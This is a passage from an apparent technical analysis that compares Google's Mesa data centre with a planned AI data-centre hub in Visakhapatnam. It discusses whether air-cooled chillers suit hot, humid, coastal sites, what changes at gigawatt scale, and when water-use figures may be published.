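| Mesa | Very hot and dry | 70,000 square metres when complete | Liquid in a closed loop | Partly open since 2025 |
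| Visakhapatnam | Hot and humid | 1 to 2.5 GW over three sites | Probably liquid | Under construction |

Mesa is the closest match. Its site covers 187 acres, according to Data Center Dynamics. That is slightly more than the campus beside the Mudasarlova reservoir, but Mesa's planned floor area is only a little over half that of the campus. Google has not said how densely it packs the chips at Mesa, and the racks it installs in Visakhapatnam from 2028 could produce far more heat than Mesa's.

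The performance of air-cooled chillers depends mainly on air temperature rather than humidity, so Mesa is a fair test of whether they can work in hot weather, even though its air is dry. But it doesn't show how much more electricity they would use than cooling towers in humid air, or how well their outdoor coils would withstand salty air, which corrodes metal and will be a problem at Rambilli, close to the sea.

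None of these sites provides operating data for air cooling at 1 GW. An operator builds a large plant by adding more units of the same kind, so size matters less for the individual machines than for how they work together. When thousands of units run side by side, warm exhaust from one row can enter the next, and the noise adds up. A 64 MW site like Canelones would provide little evidence about either problem.

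A year of PUE and WUE figures from an air-cooled AI site in Chennai or Singapore would be a better guide to the effects of humidity and sea air. Mesa's first full calendar year of operation is 2026. Google usually publishes its environmental report in the middle of the following year, so Mesa's water use could be public about a year before the Visakhapatnam hub is due to open.
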